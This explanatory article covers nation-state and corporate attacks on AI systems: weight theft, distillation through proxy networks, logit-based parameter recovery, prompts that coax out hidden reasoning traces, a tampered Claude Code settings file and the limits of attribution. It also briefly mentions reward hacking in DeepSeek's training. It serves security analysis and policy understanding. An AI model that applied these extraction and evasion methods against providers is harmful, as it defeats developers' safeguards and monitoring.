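# Nation-state targeting of AI systems: model copying, theft, supply-chain compromise and the problem of attribution

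## What counts as a state attack on an AI system?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. To train the model, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers. The developer then keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send in questions through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another. The model also relies on ordinary software, much of it free code that volunteers maintain, and on the data centres where everything runs.

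AI companies, security firms and the US government have accused foreign states, or companies and hacking groups close to them, of interfering with nearly every part of AI systems. Calling an incident a state attack on an AI system means claiming both that the system was the target and that a government was behind the operation. Public evidence often supports one of these claims but doesn't settle the other.

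### What there is to attack

| Target | What it consists of | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file of numbers that training produces | A complete working copy |
| Outputs | The model's answers and, where an attacker can get them, its reasoning traces (the working it writes before an answer) | A partial copy, by training another model on them |
| Research secrets | Model designs, training methods, source code, plans | Knowledge of how to build a similar model and of what a rival will do next |
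| Training data | Text, images and code that the model learns from | Knowledge, for someone who reads the data; influence over the model's behaviour, for someone who alters it |
| Software dependencies | Code libraries, connectors and add-ons that developers take from others | Passwords and access keys, a way into the developer or its customers, sometimes influence over behaviour |
| Chips and data centres | The hardware, with its power and cooling | Disruption, and sometimes knowledge |

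RAND (2024), an American research organisation, surveyed this range in a study of AI security and then confined itself to the weights, mainly for economic reasons. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. The weights hold the result of that money, data and expertise, and anyone who wants to reproduce them independently has to pay again. A thief needs chips to run the model on, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the model's basic layout, but might be able to infer it from the file itself. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones these figures describe, but for any model that is expensive to train, running a stolen copy still costs far less than making the original. The thief also escapes the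 developer's monitoring and restrictions.

Weights are easier to defend in one respect: a leading model takes up terabytes, and a security team can watch for a transfer of that size. Architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can remember it and many employees need to know it. Training data often come from the public web or commercial brokers, so a developer may have little that a rival could not collect for itself. That openness also makes training data a promising place to plant malicious content, since anyone who can publish a web page can try to get it into the next model's training set.

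The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* says that stealing advanced technology used to require penetrating a company's network, but a customer's ordinary API access is now enough to attempt to clone some of a model's abilities. The method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models. When it violates a provider's terms, it is a form of model extraction, and it produces a model that resembles the original in chosen areas. Whether this counts as an "attack" is debatable, because the copier may have broken only a contract, but Google and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, both call it one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese AI developers of the practice and says that it typically involves fake accounts and stolen payment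 cards.

Google saw the most activity in early 2026 around software dependencies. The May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* judged the leading models highly resistant to direct compromise, and the code around them much less so. Its main example was LiteLLM, a program that companies use to connect to several AI providers at once. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised LiteLLM and several other widely used tools, and to have planted a program that steals credentials. TeamPCP is a criminal group that made its money through ransomware and extortion partners, so this was an attack on AI software but not a state attack.

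### Target or tool

The May edition has separate headings for "AI as a Tool" and "AI as a Target". An Iranian government-backed group that Google tracks as APT42 used AI as a tool when it gave Gemini the biography of a person it wanted to deceive and asked for a persona or scenario that would get that person to respond. (APT stands for advanced persistent threat, a skilled, long-running hacking group, usually one that analysts believe works for a state.) The victim was the person in the biography, and Gemini did work that a competent human assistant could have done.

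A campaign that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in February 2026 is an example of AI as the target. The attacker sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to make it write out its full reasoning in the user's own language, instead of the summary it normally shows. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the attacker wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

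Google's account of 2025 almost entirely separates state use of AI from attacks on AI models. Its analysts saw government-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia using AI as a tool, but saw no direct attack on a leading model by any APT group they track. The extraction attempts came from private companies and researchers around the world. This is one company's view, and it covers only groups the company had already identified. If a state worked through an ordinary-looking firm, Google would count the activity as private-sector.

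Headlines tend to run state hacking and model copying by private companies together. TechRadar's *AI malware, Gemini lures and more* listed the cloning of AI models by "threat actors" alongside state-sponsored phishing. ITPro covered both the hackers and the copying companies under the headline *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. Google's own announcement, *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI*, also put the copying under a title about threat actors, though it described it as a type of corporate espionage by private firms. Anthropic's September 2026 report likewise groups distillation with spying, dating scams and weapons research. Security professionals use "threat actor" for anyone who does something hostile, but general readers take it to mean hackers or spies. The best-known case, the 2025 espionage campaign that a suspected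 state-sponsored group ran through Claude, was an attack that used AI as a tool.

Some cases belong under both headings. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, drawing on Google's November 2026 edition, describes attacks on cryptocurrency platforms by a North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. The group altered a settings file belonging to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so that starting the assistant also downloaded a backdoor, a hidden means of entry, onto the victim's computer. The case counts as targeting AI because the attackers tampered with an AI product, but they seem to have been after the cryptocurrency firms, and Claude's weights and abilities were untouched.

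### How close the state has to be

The second claim, that a government was behind an operation, is a matter of degree. In *Beyond Attribution*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Healey (2012) described attacks that governments ignore, encourage, support or conduct. He thought that analysts were too fixated on technical forensics and that it was more useful to ask which nation was responsible. Six steps are enough to describe government involvement in attacks on AI. The examples below are invented, including the country, Arvania, and its victim, an American AI developer.

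1. Run by a state service. Salaried officers of Arvania's signals intelligence agency break into the developer's servers and take the weights.
2. Directed through a contractor. The agency hires a private hacking firm, gives it a list of the developer's engineers and pays on delivery.
3. Supported. An Arvanian company decides for itself to copy the model by querying it, and a ministry that knows the plan pays for the computing.
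4. Tolerated. A criminal gang sells stolen access to the model. The Arvanian police have the gang's names and leave it alone so long as its victims are foreign.
5. Merely known about. An official learns at a trade dinner that a local start-up trains on the American model's answers. He neither helps nor has any decision to make about it.
6. Not shown. The queries come from Arvanian internet addresses during Arvanian office hours, and nobody has produced anything that connects them with the government.

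The last step describes the evidence and leaves the state's actual role open. Arvania's government may have ordered the whole thing.

Writers draw the line at different points on this scale. *Cyber Red Flags*, from the German think tank interface, counts an operation as "state-backed" if a state at least encourages it, but not if the state merely tolerates or knows about it. Lawyers set a stricter test. In a statement reproduced by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, Canada holds states responsible for the acts of outsiders who work on their instruction or under their direction or control. The invented hacking firm clearly meets that test, but the company with a ministry paying for its computing may well not. The phrase "China-based", which AI companies often use, gives a location but not the degree of state involvement.

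### What "high confidence" means

Attackers rarely admit responsibility, so analysts attach a level of confidence to their judgements. *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, published by the security firm Sophos, defines three levels adapted from the scale of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence. High confidence generally requires consistent, good-quality reporting from several sources, few gaps and assumptions, and little scope for deception by the attacker. The analysts must also have considered other explanations. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but lacks corroboration, and some of it may contradict the judgement. Low confidence covers fragmentary or dated information, doubtful sources, and conclusions that depend on many assumptions. Sophos gives no percentages for these levels and warns that even a high-confidence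 judgement may be wrong.

Readers also have to check which claim a confidence level applies to. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group had "high confidence" that a criminal group had used an AI model to find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw. That confidence was about the tool, and it rested on the attack code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. When Anthropic attributes copying campaigns to particular Chinese companies with high confidence, its confidence is about the link between the accounts and the companies. A link from a company to the Chinese government would need separate evidence and a separate confidence level.

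Much attribution language is looser than this. Anthropic describes one operator's methods and choice of targets as "consistent with" Russian state espionage. It also describes its own attribution as consistent with public reporting about Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government ties to Russia's foreign intelligence service. "Consistent with" means only that nothing contradicts the idea, and it matches none of the three levels. Governments are often no more exact. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that the states it examined cited technical evidence only occasionally and gave a confidence level in only a few cases.

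### Why a state would want a rival's model

The obvious reason to copy a model is to save resources. Anthropic claims that distillation gives the copier a leading model's capabilities for a fraction of the time, computing power and money, and Google claims much the same. But any company has this motive, with or without government backing, so a copied model is weak evidence that a state was involved.

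China's shortage of advanced chips gives it an added motive to steal or copy AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, under rules it has revised several times. Training a leading model requires many of these chips at once, and stealing the weights avoids that step. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and many of them to serve millions of users, so theft only partly relieves the shortage. Distillation relieves it less, because the copier must still train its own model.

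Governments may also steal a model for military and intelligence use. State hacking groups already use commercial models, but a provider can watch its customers, refuse their requests and cut them off. Google reports that Gemini refused to build what one Chinese group, UNC795, asked for, and that the company disabled the group's accounts. A government that held the weights would face neither obstacle. Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND study, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it was "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly to national security within two years. About two years later, in May 2026, Google described the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them.

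Some developers publish their models' weights, which a state can download without committing a crime. Stealing a model therefore benefits a state only to the extent that the best secret model is better than the best free one. A state that wants to slow a rival down would mainly target data centres and training data, and would not obtain a model by doing so.

### Who publishes the evidence

AI companies hold the best evidence, because only they can see who queries their models. Anthropic says it publishes out of a responsibility to disclose misuse, but it also competes with the companies it accuses. Google sells threat intelligence, and its February report appeared under a link to request a demonstration. Both have more reason to describe attacks they stopped than attacks that worked. Google's account of the 100,000-prompt campaign, for example, ends with its systems detecting the campaign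 in real time. Anthropic has been somewhat more forthcoming, and concedes that some attempts to extract Claude's reasoning succeeded.

Security vendors sell protection against the dangers they describe, and they can be hard to distinguish from independent researchers. RAND's study of how to secure AI model weights, funded by gifts from its supporters, calls for far more investment in security than AI companies were on course to make. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 worked for leading AI companies. Dan Lahav, a co-author, heads the security company Irregular, which promotes the study in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page on its website. These ties do not make the study wrong, and RAND was open about its funding and affiliations.

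Governments name attackers partly to deter them. Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* cites the Dutch defence strategy, which holds that a state will weigh an attack differently once it expects public blame. Deterrence does not require a government to show its evidence, and Canada holds that states have no obligation to do so. In October 2016, US officials said they were confident that Russia had hacked the Democratic National Committee but offered no evidence, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*. Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, observes that attribution usually rests on limited evidence and the reputation of whoever makes it.

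States accused of cyber attacks deny them. When NATO blamed China for the Hafnium intrusions, a 2021 campaign against Microsoft email servers, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the technical details "do not constitute a complete chain of evidence" and called the United States the world's largest source of cyber attacks. Kuehn (2023), who records the exchange, points out that the two sides have no agreed standard of proof. A guilty government and an innocent one would probably issue the same denial, so an outsider learns very little from it. The complaint about missing evidence is harder to dismiss, because accusing governments often keep their evidence secret.

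## How can a model be copied by asking it questions?

Someone who can only send a model questions and read its answers can copy it by distillation. They can also try to calculate some of its weights from the answers, which is called parameter recovery. Researchers recovered a small part of several OpenAI models this way in 2024, and providers then changed their APIs to make it harder. The current accusations are about distillation.

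### Recovering the weights

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. It then multiplies that vector by a large grid of weights, the final layer, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W × h

Here h is the hidden vector, W is the final layer and z is the list of scores. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The list of scores is much longer than the hidden vector. Meta's early LLaMA models scored 32,000 tokens, but their hidden vectors had only 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, depending on the model's size.

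In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this imbalance to measure the length of the hidden vector from outside and then recover W. For example, suppose a model has four words and two hidden numbers, and its final layer gives "cat" the weights (1, 0), "dog" (0, 1), "sat" (1, 1) and "ran" (2, −1). An attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores.

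| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | cat | dog | sat | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The score for "ran" after prompt A, for instance, is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Each of prompt C's scores is twice A's score minus B's. The scores for any later prompt will also be some mixture of A's and B's, because two hidden numbers can vary in only two independent ways. The attacker counts the independent responses, a number called the rank, and learns that the hidden vector has two numbers. If it had three, a third response would usually have been independent too.

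The same responses reveal most of W. The scores for A and B, written side by side as columns, form a grid of four rows and two columns, which equals W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two grid. More prompts will not remove this unknown factor. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for a standard language model, no one can recover W exactly this way.

In practice, computers round their numbers. Later responses are therefore never perfect mixtures of earlier ones, so the team had to look for the point where new responses added only rounding error. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 2,048 hidden numbers, they found that point at 2,047. Commercial APIs also did not show every score. OpenAI's showed probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The team could rebuild the whole list of scores by raising different tokens into the top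 five and correcting for the increase.

The attack was cheap. Finding that OpenAI's ada model has 1,024 hidden numbers cost about $1, and extracting its whole final layer cost $4. For babbage, which has 2,048, the costs were $2 and $12. Finding how many hidden numbers two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo have cost $200 and $800. The team estimated that extracting their final layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. OpenAI had given permission for the experiment, confirmed that the counts were right, and asked the team not to publish the figure for GPT-3.5-turbo. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found much the same method, and published an estimate of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

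Every version of Carlini and colleagues' attack required customers to be able to adjust token scores, so providers had an obvious feature to restrict. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to the attack.

Even before those changes, the attack could recover only a model's final layer, which in the largest LLaMA model holds about 262 million of 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. The layers that compute the hidden vector remain secret, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract them, because those layers do more than multiply and add. They thought knowing the final layer had no immediate practical use. Their result mattered because nobody had previously extracted any exact weights from a commercial language model.

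### Training on the answers

In distillation, the copier trains its own model, the student, to write what the original model, the teacher, would write, without taking the teacher's weights. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss. How the copier calculates the loss depends on how much of the teacher's output it can see.

Suppose the text so far is "After the storm the road was". The teacher gives a probability of 0.7 to "wet", 0.2 to "slippery" and 0.1 to "closed". If the copier can see these figures, the loss for the next word is

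loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i, qᵢ is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A student that gives the three words 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.99. The loss is lowest, at 0.80, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student therefore learns the teacher's second and third choices along with its favourite.

A copier who sees only text has less to work with. If the teacher wrote "wet", the loss is

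loss = −log q(wet)

and the student learns to make "wet" more likely, but gets no guidance about "slippery" or "closed". The copier can compensate by asking more often. Over many answers the teacher will write "wet" about 70% of the time and "slippery" about 20%, and the average loss comes out the same as if the probabilities had been visible. Hiding the probabilities makes distillation less efficient but does not prevent it. Most APIs do hide the full list, and Finlayson and colleagues suspected that fear of distillation was one reason, along with the expense of sending so much data.

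The copier adds up the loss over every token of every answer. When only text is available, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. Here the teacher model generates those examples instead of people.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe such an experiment in full in *s1*. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Gemini model answer each one and show its reasoning. They removed failed queries and badly formatted questions, then any question that either of two Qwen models (open models from the Chinese company Alibaba) could already answer. From the remaining 24,496 they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Training a Qwen model on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven hours of one chip's time.

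Before training, the Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Afterwards it solved 15, and 17 when the researchers made it think longer. The Gemini model that supplied the answers solved 18. With only 30 problems, a difference of one or two means little, but the jump from 8 to 15 is hard to attribute to chance.

### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

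The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number below 1,000. A student model trained only on the answer has about one token to imitate and must find the method itself. A reasoning trace gives it every intermediate step. The mathematics examples in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of that name, averaged 6,094 tokens.

Traces also contain explicit checking and second thoughts. DeepSeek's researchers argue that human-written answers often lack these, and that models learn less from such answers as a result. Checking seems to matter more than whether a particular trace reaches the right answer. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions that Muennighoff and colleagues used were correct by their own grading. They deliberately kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process.

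Providers therefore have reason to withhold full traces, and copiers have looked for ways around this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it, step by step. Claude's reply is a reconstruction and may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. But if a student model can learn from traces that are wrong nearly half the time, it can probably learn from plausible reconstructions too, although the s1 experiment did not test this.

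### The teacher as examiner

A copier can also use the teacher model to score the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic says that one campaign used Claude as a reward model by giving it grading tasks with a marking scheme.

DeepSeek's method for R1 shows how scores turn into training. The student writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets an "advantage":

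advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If a teacher gives four essays 2, 4, 4 and 6 out of 10, the average is 4 and the standard deviation about 1.41. The best essay has an advantage of +1.41, the worst −1.41 and the others zero. Training then makes the student more likely to write like the best one and less likely to write like the worst.

A copier hardly needs a teacher to judge answers in mathematics and code, because a program can check them. A teacher's judgement is valuable for tasks like writing or giving advice, which no simple rule can mark. The copier can stop querying the teacher once it has enough judgements to train a separate reward model, which then does the scoring. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, each judged four times by its own earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, for a total of at least 264,000 judgements. Someone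 could do the same with a rival's model as the judge.

A student that trains for long against a model's scores learns to score well without answering well, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek reported using the preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training, because using them for longer made reward hacking more likely.

A student model trained to copy the teacher's answers is unlikely to surpass them. If the teacher instead scores the student's own attempts, the student could in principle overtake it on tasks where judging an answer is easier than producing one. Anthropic also says that some copiers use Claude to write tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own attempts at those tasks.

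### How many answers it takes

The number of questions needed depends on how much of the model's ability the copier wants to reproduce. The table shows test scores, in per cent, that Muennighoff and colleagues compiled for models of about the same size. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition maths problems.

| Model | Teacher | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
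|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None (s1's starting point) | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, without extra thinking time | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1-distill | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Training on a thousand examples improved s1 greatly, but further gains took far more examples. R1-distill and Bespoke-32B had the same teacher, and R1-distill used 47 times as many examples to score nine points higher on AIME and four points higher on GPQA. The choice of examples also matters. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 at random from their collection of 59,000, the student did much worse than with the 1,000 they had selected, while training on the whole collection brought no substantial gain over the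 selected set. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how much a copier has learned, since a copier could get more from a few thousand well-chosen exchanges than from a hundred thousand poorly chosen ones.

R1-distill is the best-documented case of large-scale distillation, and it was legitimate because DeepSeek was distilling its own model. The dataset had 804,745 examples, about 600,000 of reasoning and 200,000 of other tasks such as writing and translation. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, or roughly 4.3 billion in total. Collecting a similar dataset through a rival's API would take more than 800,000 exchanges, because DeepSeek generated several answers to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones.

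DeepSeek also tried running reinforcement learning directly on a small model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the R1 project developed, quotes DeepSeek's finding that this "may not even achieve the performance of distillation". *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents the comparison as the project's own report. If the finding holds generally, a developer without enough chips for its own large-scale reinforcement learning has a strong reason to train on the answers of a model that has already had that training.

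Other published projects have used quantities between these extremes. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a Qwen model.

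Most of these figures concern mathematics and science in models from 2024 and early 2025. The copying campaigns that Anthropic describes targeted coding and the use of software tools, where one example may be a long session of edits, tests and corrections. There is less public evidence about how many such examples a student model needs. A February 2026 paper by researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan, also in the Reuters review, addressed a small part of the problem. They used GPT-4o to write plans for several AI agents working together on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to organise such work.

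### What the copy inherits

A distilled model is rarely as good as its teacher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, 97.3% on MATH500 and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. R1-distill came within three points on MATH500 but was more than nine behind on GPQA, probably because GPQA depends more on knowledge. A few thousand tokens of reasoning can show a student how to approach a problem but can't supply all the chemistry it never learned. Size may also explain part of the gap, since R1 has 671 billion weights and R1-distill has 32 billion.

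The copier therefore needs a capable model to begin with. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that a model acquires much of its potential for reasoning in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from huge quantities of text, and that later training brings this out. The s1 result fits that view, because 1,000 examples are very unlikely to have taught the Qwen model mathematics from scratch. Distillation shortens the last stage of development, but somebody still has to pay for pre-training. A copier can avoid much of that cost by starting from a free model, as the s1 team did.

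A copied model is also likely to be weak at skills its examples don't cover. DeepSeek's researchers warn that narrow training data can leave a model unable to cope with unfamiliar situations, and that errors in the data can pass into its behaviour. Most of their own 800,000 examples were single questions with single answers, which they say may have limited R1 in longer conversations. A copier also has to go back to the teacher for each new advance. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves cautioned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

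A model can learn from another model's answers without its developer intending it. DeepSeek says that the web pages in V3's training data included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It also says it did not deliberately add such material in the final phase of pre-training, a claim outsiders can't easily check. But the web contains a great deal of AI-written text, so a resemblance between two models is weak evidence that one company set out to copy the other.

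Anthropic claims that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It published no test of this, but there are good reasons to expect it. Some of a provider's protections are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and these stay on the provider's servers. The copy can pick up the original's tendency to refuse dangerous requests only from examples of refusals, and a copier who wants mathematics and code has no reason to collect those. Some copiers may also want the protections gone. Google Threat Intelligence Group gives the example of an adversary who copies a coding model to use its abilities without guardrails.

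However, a copy's developer can make it safer by adding safeguards. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model for R1 on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also acknowledged that users could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that anyone who downloads the model can weaken its protections with further training. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on American models' answers. If so, R1 is a distilled model with moderate safeguards, at least some of which DeepSeek added itself. A teacher model's safeguards probably don't carry over in distillation by themselves,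 and the copy's safety depends mostly on what the copier adds.

### How copiers get access

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems, so a company that distils under its own name risks losing its account. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused customers anywhere that are more than half owned by companies based in China or other unsupported regions. A Chinese developer who wants Claude's answers in bulk therefore has to get them through somebody else.

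A grey market exists to serve such customers. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described it for the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026, drawing partly on informal conversations with people who know it. The market centres on transfer stations, which are proxy services outside China that pass a customer's requests to an American model and send back the answers. The model's provider sees the proxy's internet address and account, while the customer pays in Chinese currency through a local app. Other businesses supply the transfer stations with accounts, foreign phone numbers and ways to pay. Some provide false identity documents, or recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. Few participants run more than one or two parts of this supply chain, so the rest can carry on when a provider shuts one down.

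A proxy may use a very large number of accounts. Anthropic uses the term "hydra cluster" for a network of fraudulent accounts that spreads its requests across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that sell access to Claude. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. Anthropic says one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The NSA, CISA and FBI list other routes, including aggregators, which offer many companies' models through a single service and can remove the details that identify a user. Some companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

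American officials tend to describe these networks as tools for distillation. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection while they extracted the abilities of American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Qian thinks this misreads the market. The customers she describes include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, most of whom just want a better or cheaper model. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, agrees and treats distillation as an offshoot of the general trade.

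Anthropic's own evidence fits Qian's account quite well. Anthropic reports that the network with 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and interprets the mixing as a way to hide the distillation. The unrelated requests could equally be the rest of the proxy's business. Both may be true, since ordinary customers' requests make distillation harder to spot whether or not anyone planned it. Either way, traffic from a transfer station is not by itself evidence of distillation, let alone of a government's involvement.

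Transfer stations typically charge 70% to 90% less than the official price. According to Qian, they do this partly by exploiting free credits and discounts and by sharing one subscription among several users. Some operators also cheat by sending requests to a weaker model than the one the customer paid for. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxies by researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test on which the real one scored about 84%. A company that distils through a dishonest proxy may therefore be training its model on a weaker model's answers, and may not notice unless it tests them.

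The operators may also make money from logs of their customers' conversations. Every question and answer passes through the transfer station's server, where the operator can keep a copy. Programmers' logs are especially useful for training because they contain real problems, long chains of reasoning and code that a person has checked. According to Qian, several Chinese developers have said that operators sell access cheaply to attract customers and make their profit from the logs.

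Qian says that nobody has verified whether operators systematically collect and sell logs, or who buys them. Uren states that they sell logs to model makers, but he relies on Qian's article, so he adds no independent evidence. There are some signs of a trade in logs. Several collections of reasoning attributed to Claude Opus 4.6 circulate on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data, with no clear account of where they came from.

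According to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026), copying a model from purchased conversations is harder to stop than copying it by direct querying. Ordinary users asked the questions for their own purposes, so their requests may not show the repetitive patterns that Anthropic looks for. A company that trains only on bought logs never has to query the provider, so the provider's records would contain nothing to connect that company with the copy.

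## What are Chinese AI companies accused of copying, and how good is the evidence?

The public accusations began in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its API into revealing reasoning traces, which OpenAI hides from customers, as Nathan Lambert recounts in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Lambert is a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that builds open models. DeepSeek's explanation was that V3 had picked up OpenAI's answers from ordinary web pages. That could explain a resemblance to ChatGPT's normal replies, but it would not explain hidden traces, because very few of those could have reached the web. Only OpenAI's logs or DeepSeek's training data could settle the matter.

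OpenAI renewed its accusations in early 2026 and described a "maturing ecosystem" whose methods changed as OpenAI added protections. In February Google reported the campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini but did not name a culprit. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says in one place that Google identified no particular actor and in another that Google's report attributed campaigns to Chinese entities with high confidence. Only the first statement fits Google's own account, in which Google referred to private companies and researchers around the world.

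Anthropic made a much more specific accusation on 23 February 2026. It said DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of one prompt and Claude's response. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. DeepSeek sometimes asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thinks were meant to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid such subjects.

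The US government made its own general accusation in the April White House memo and a more specific one in July. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, to develop Kimi K3. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he also said Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between access routes to avoid detection.

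### Claude behind other companies' chatbots

In September 2026 Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, again claiming high confidence. The totals cover periods of very different lengths, so the last column shows the daily average for each September total.

| Company | February count | September count | Period of September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
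| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | None given | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | None given | – | – |

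Anthropic had publicly accused Alibaba earlier in the year, and calls Alibaba's campaign the largest it has measured. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. Each request included a fixed instruction to write out the reasoning between text tags before answering. Anthropic says Alibaba turned the results into training examples for versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

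The most surprising allegation is that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' questions to Claude. Moonshot would forward a question that a customer had asked Kimi, then show the customer Claude's answer under Kimi's name. It also allegedly saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek is accused of checking requests for signs that they came through a coding tool such as Claude Code, and sending some of those requests to Claude Opus.

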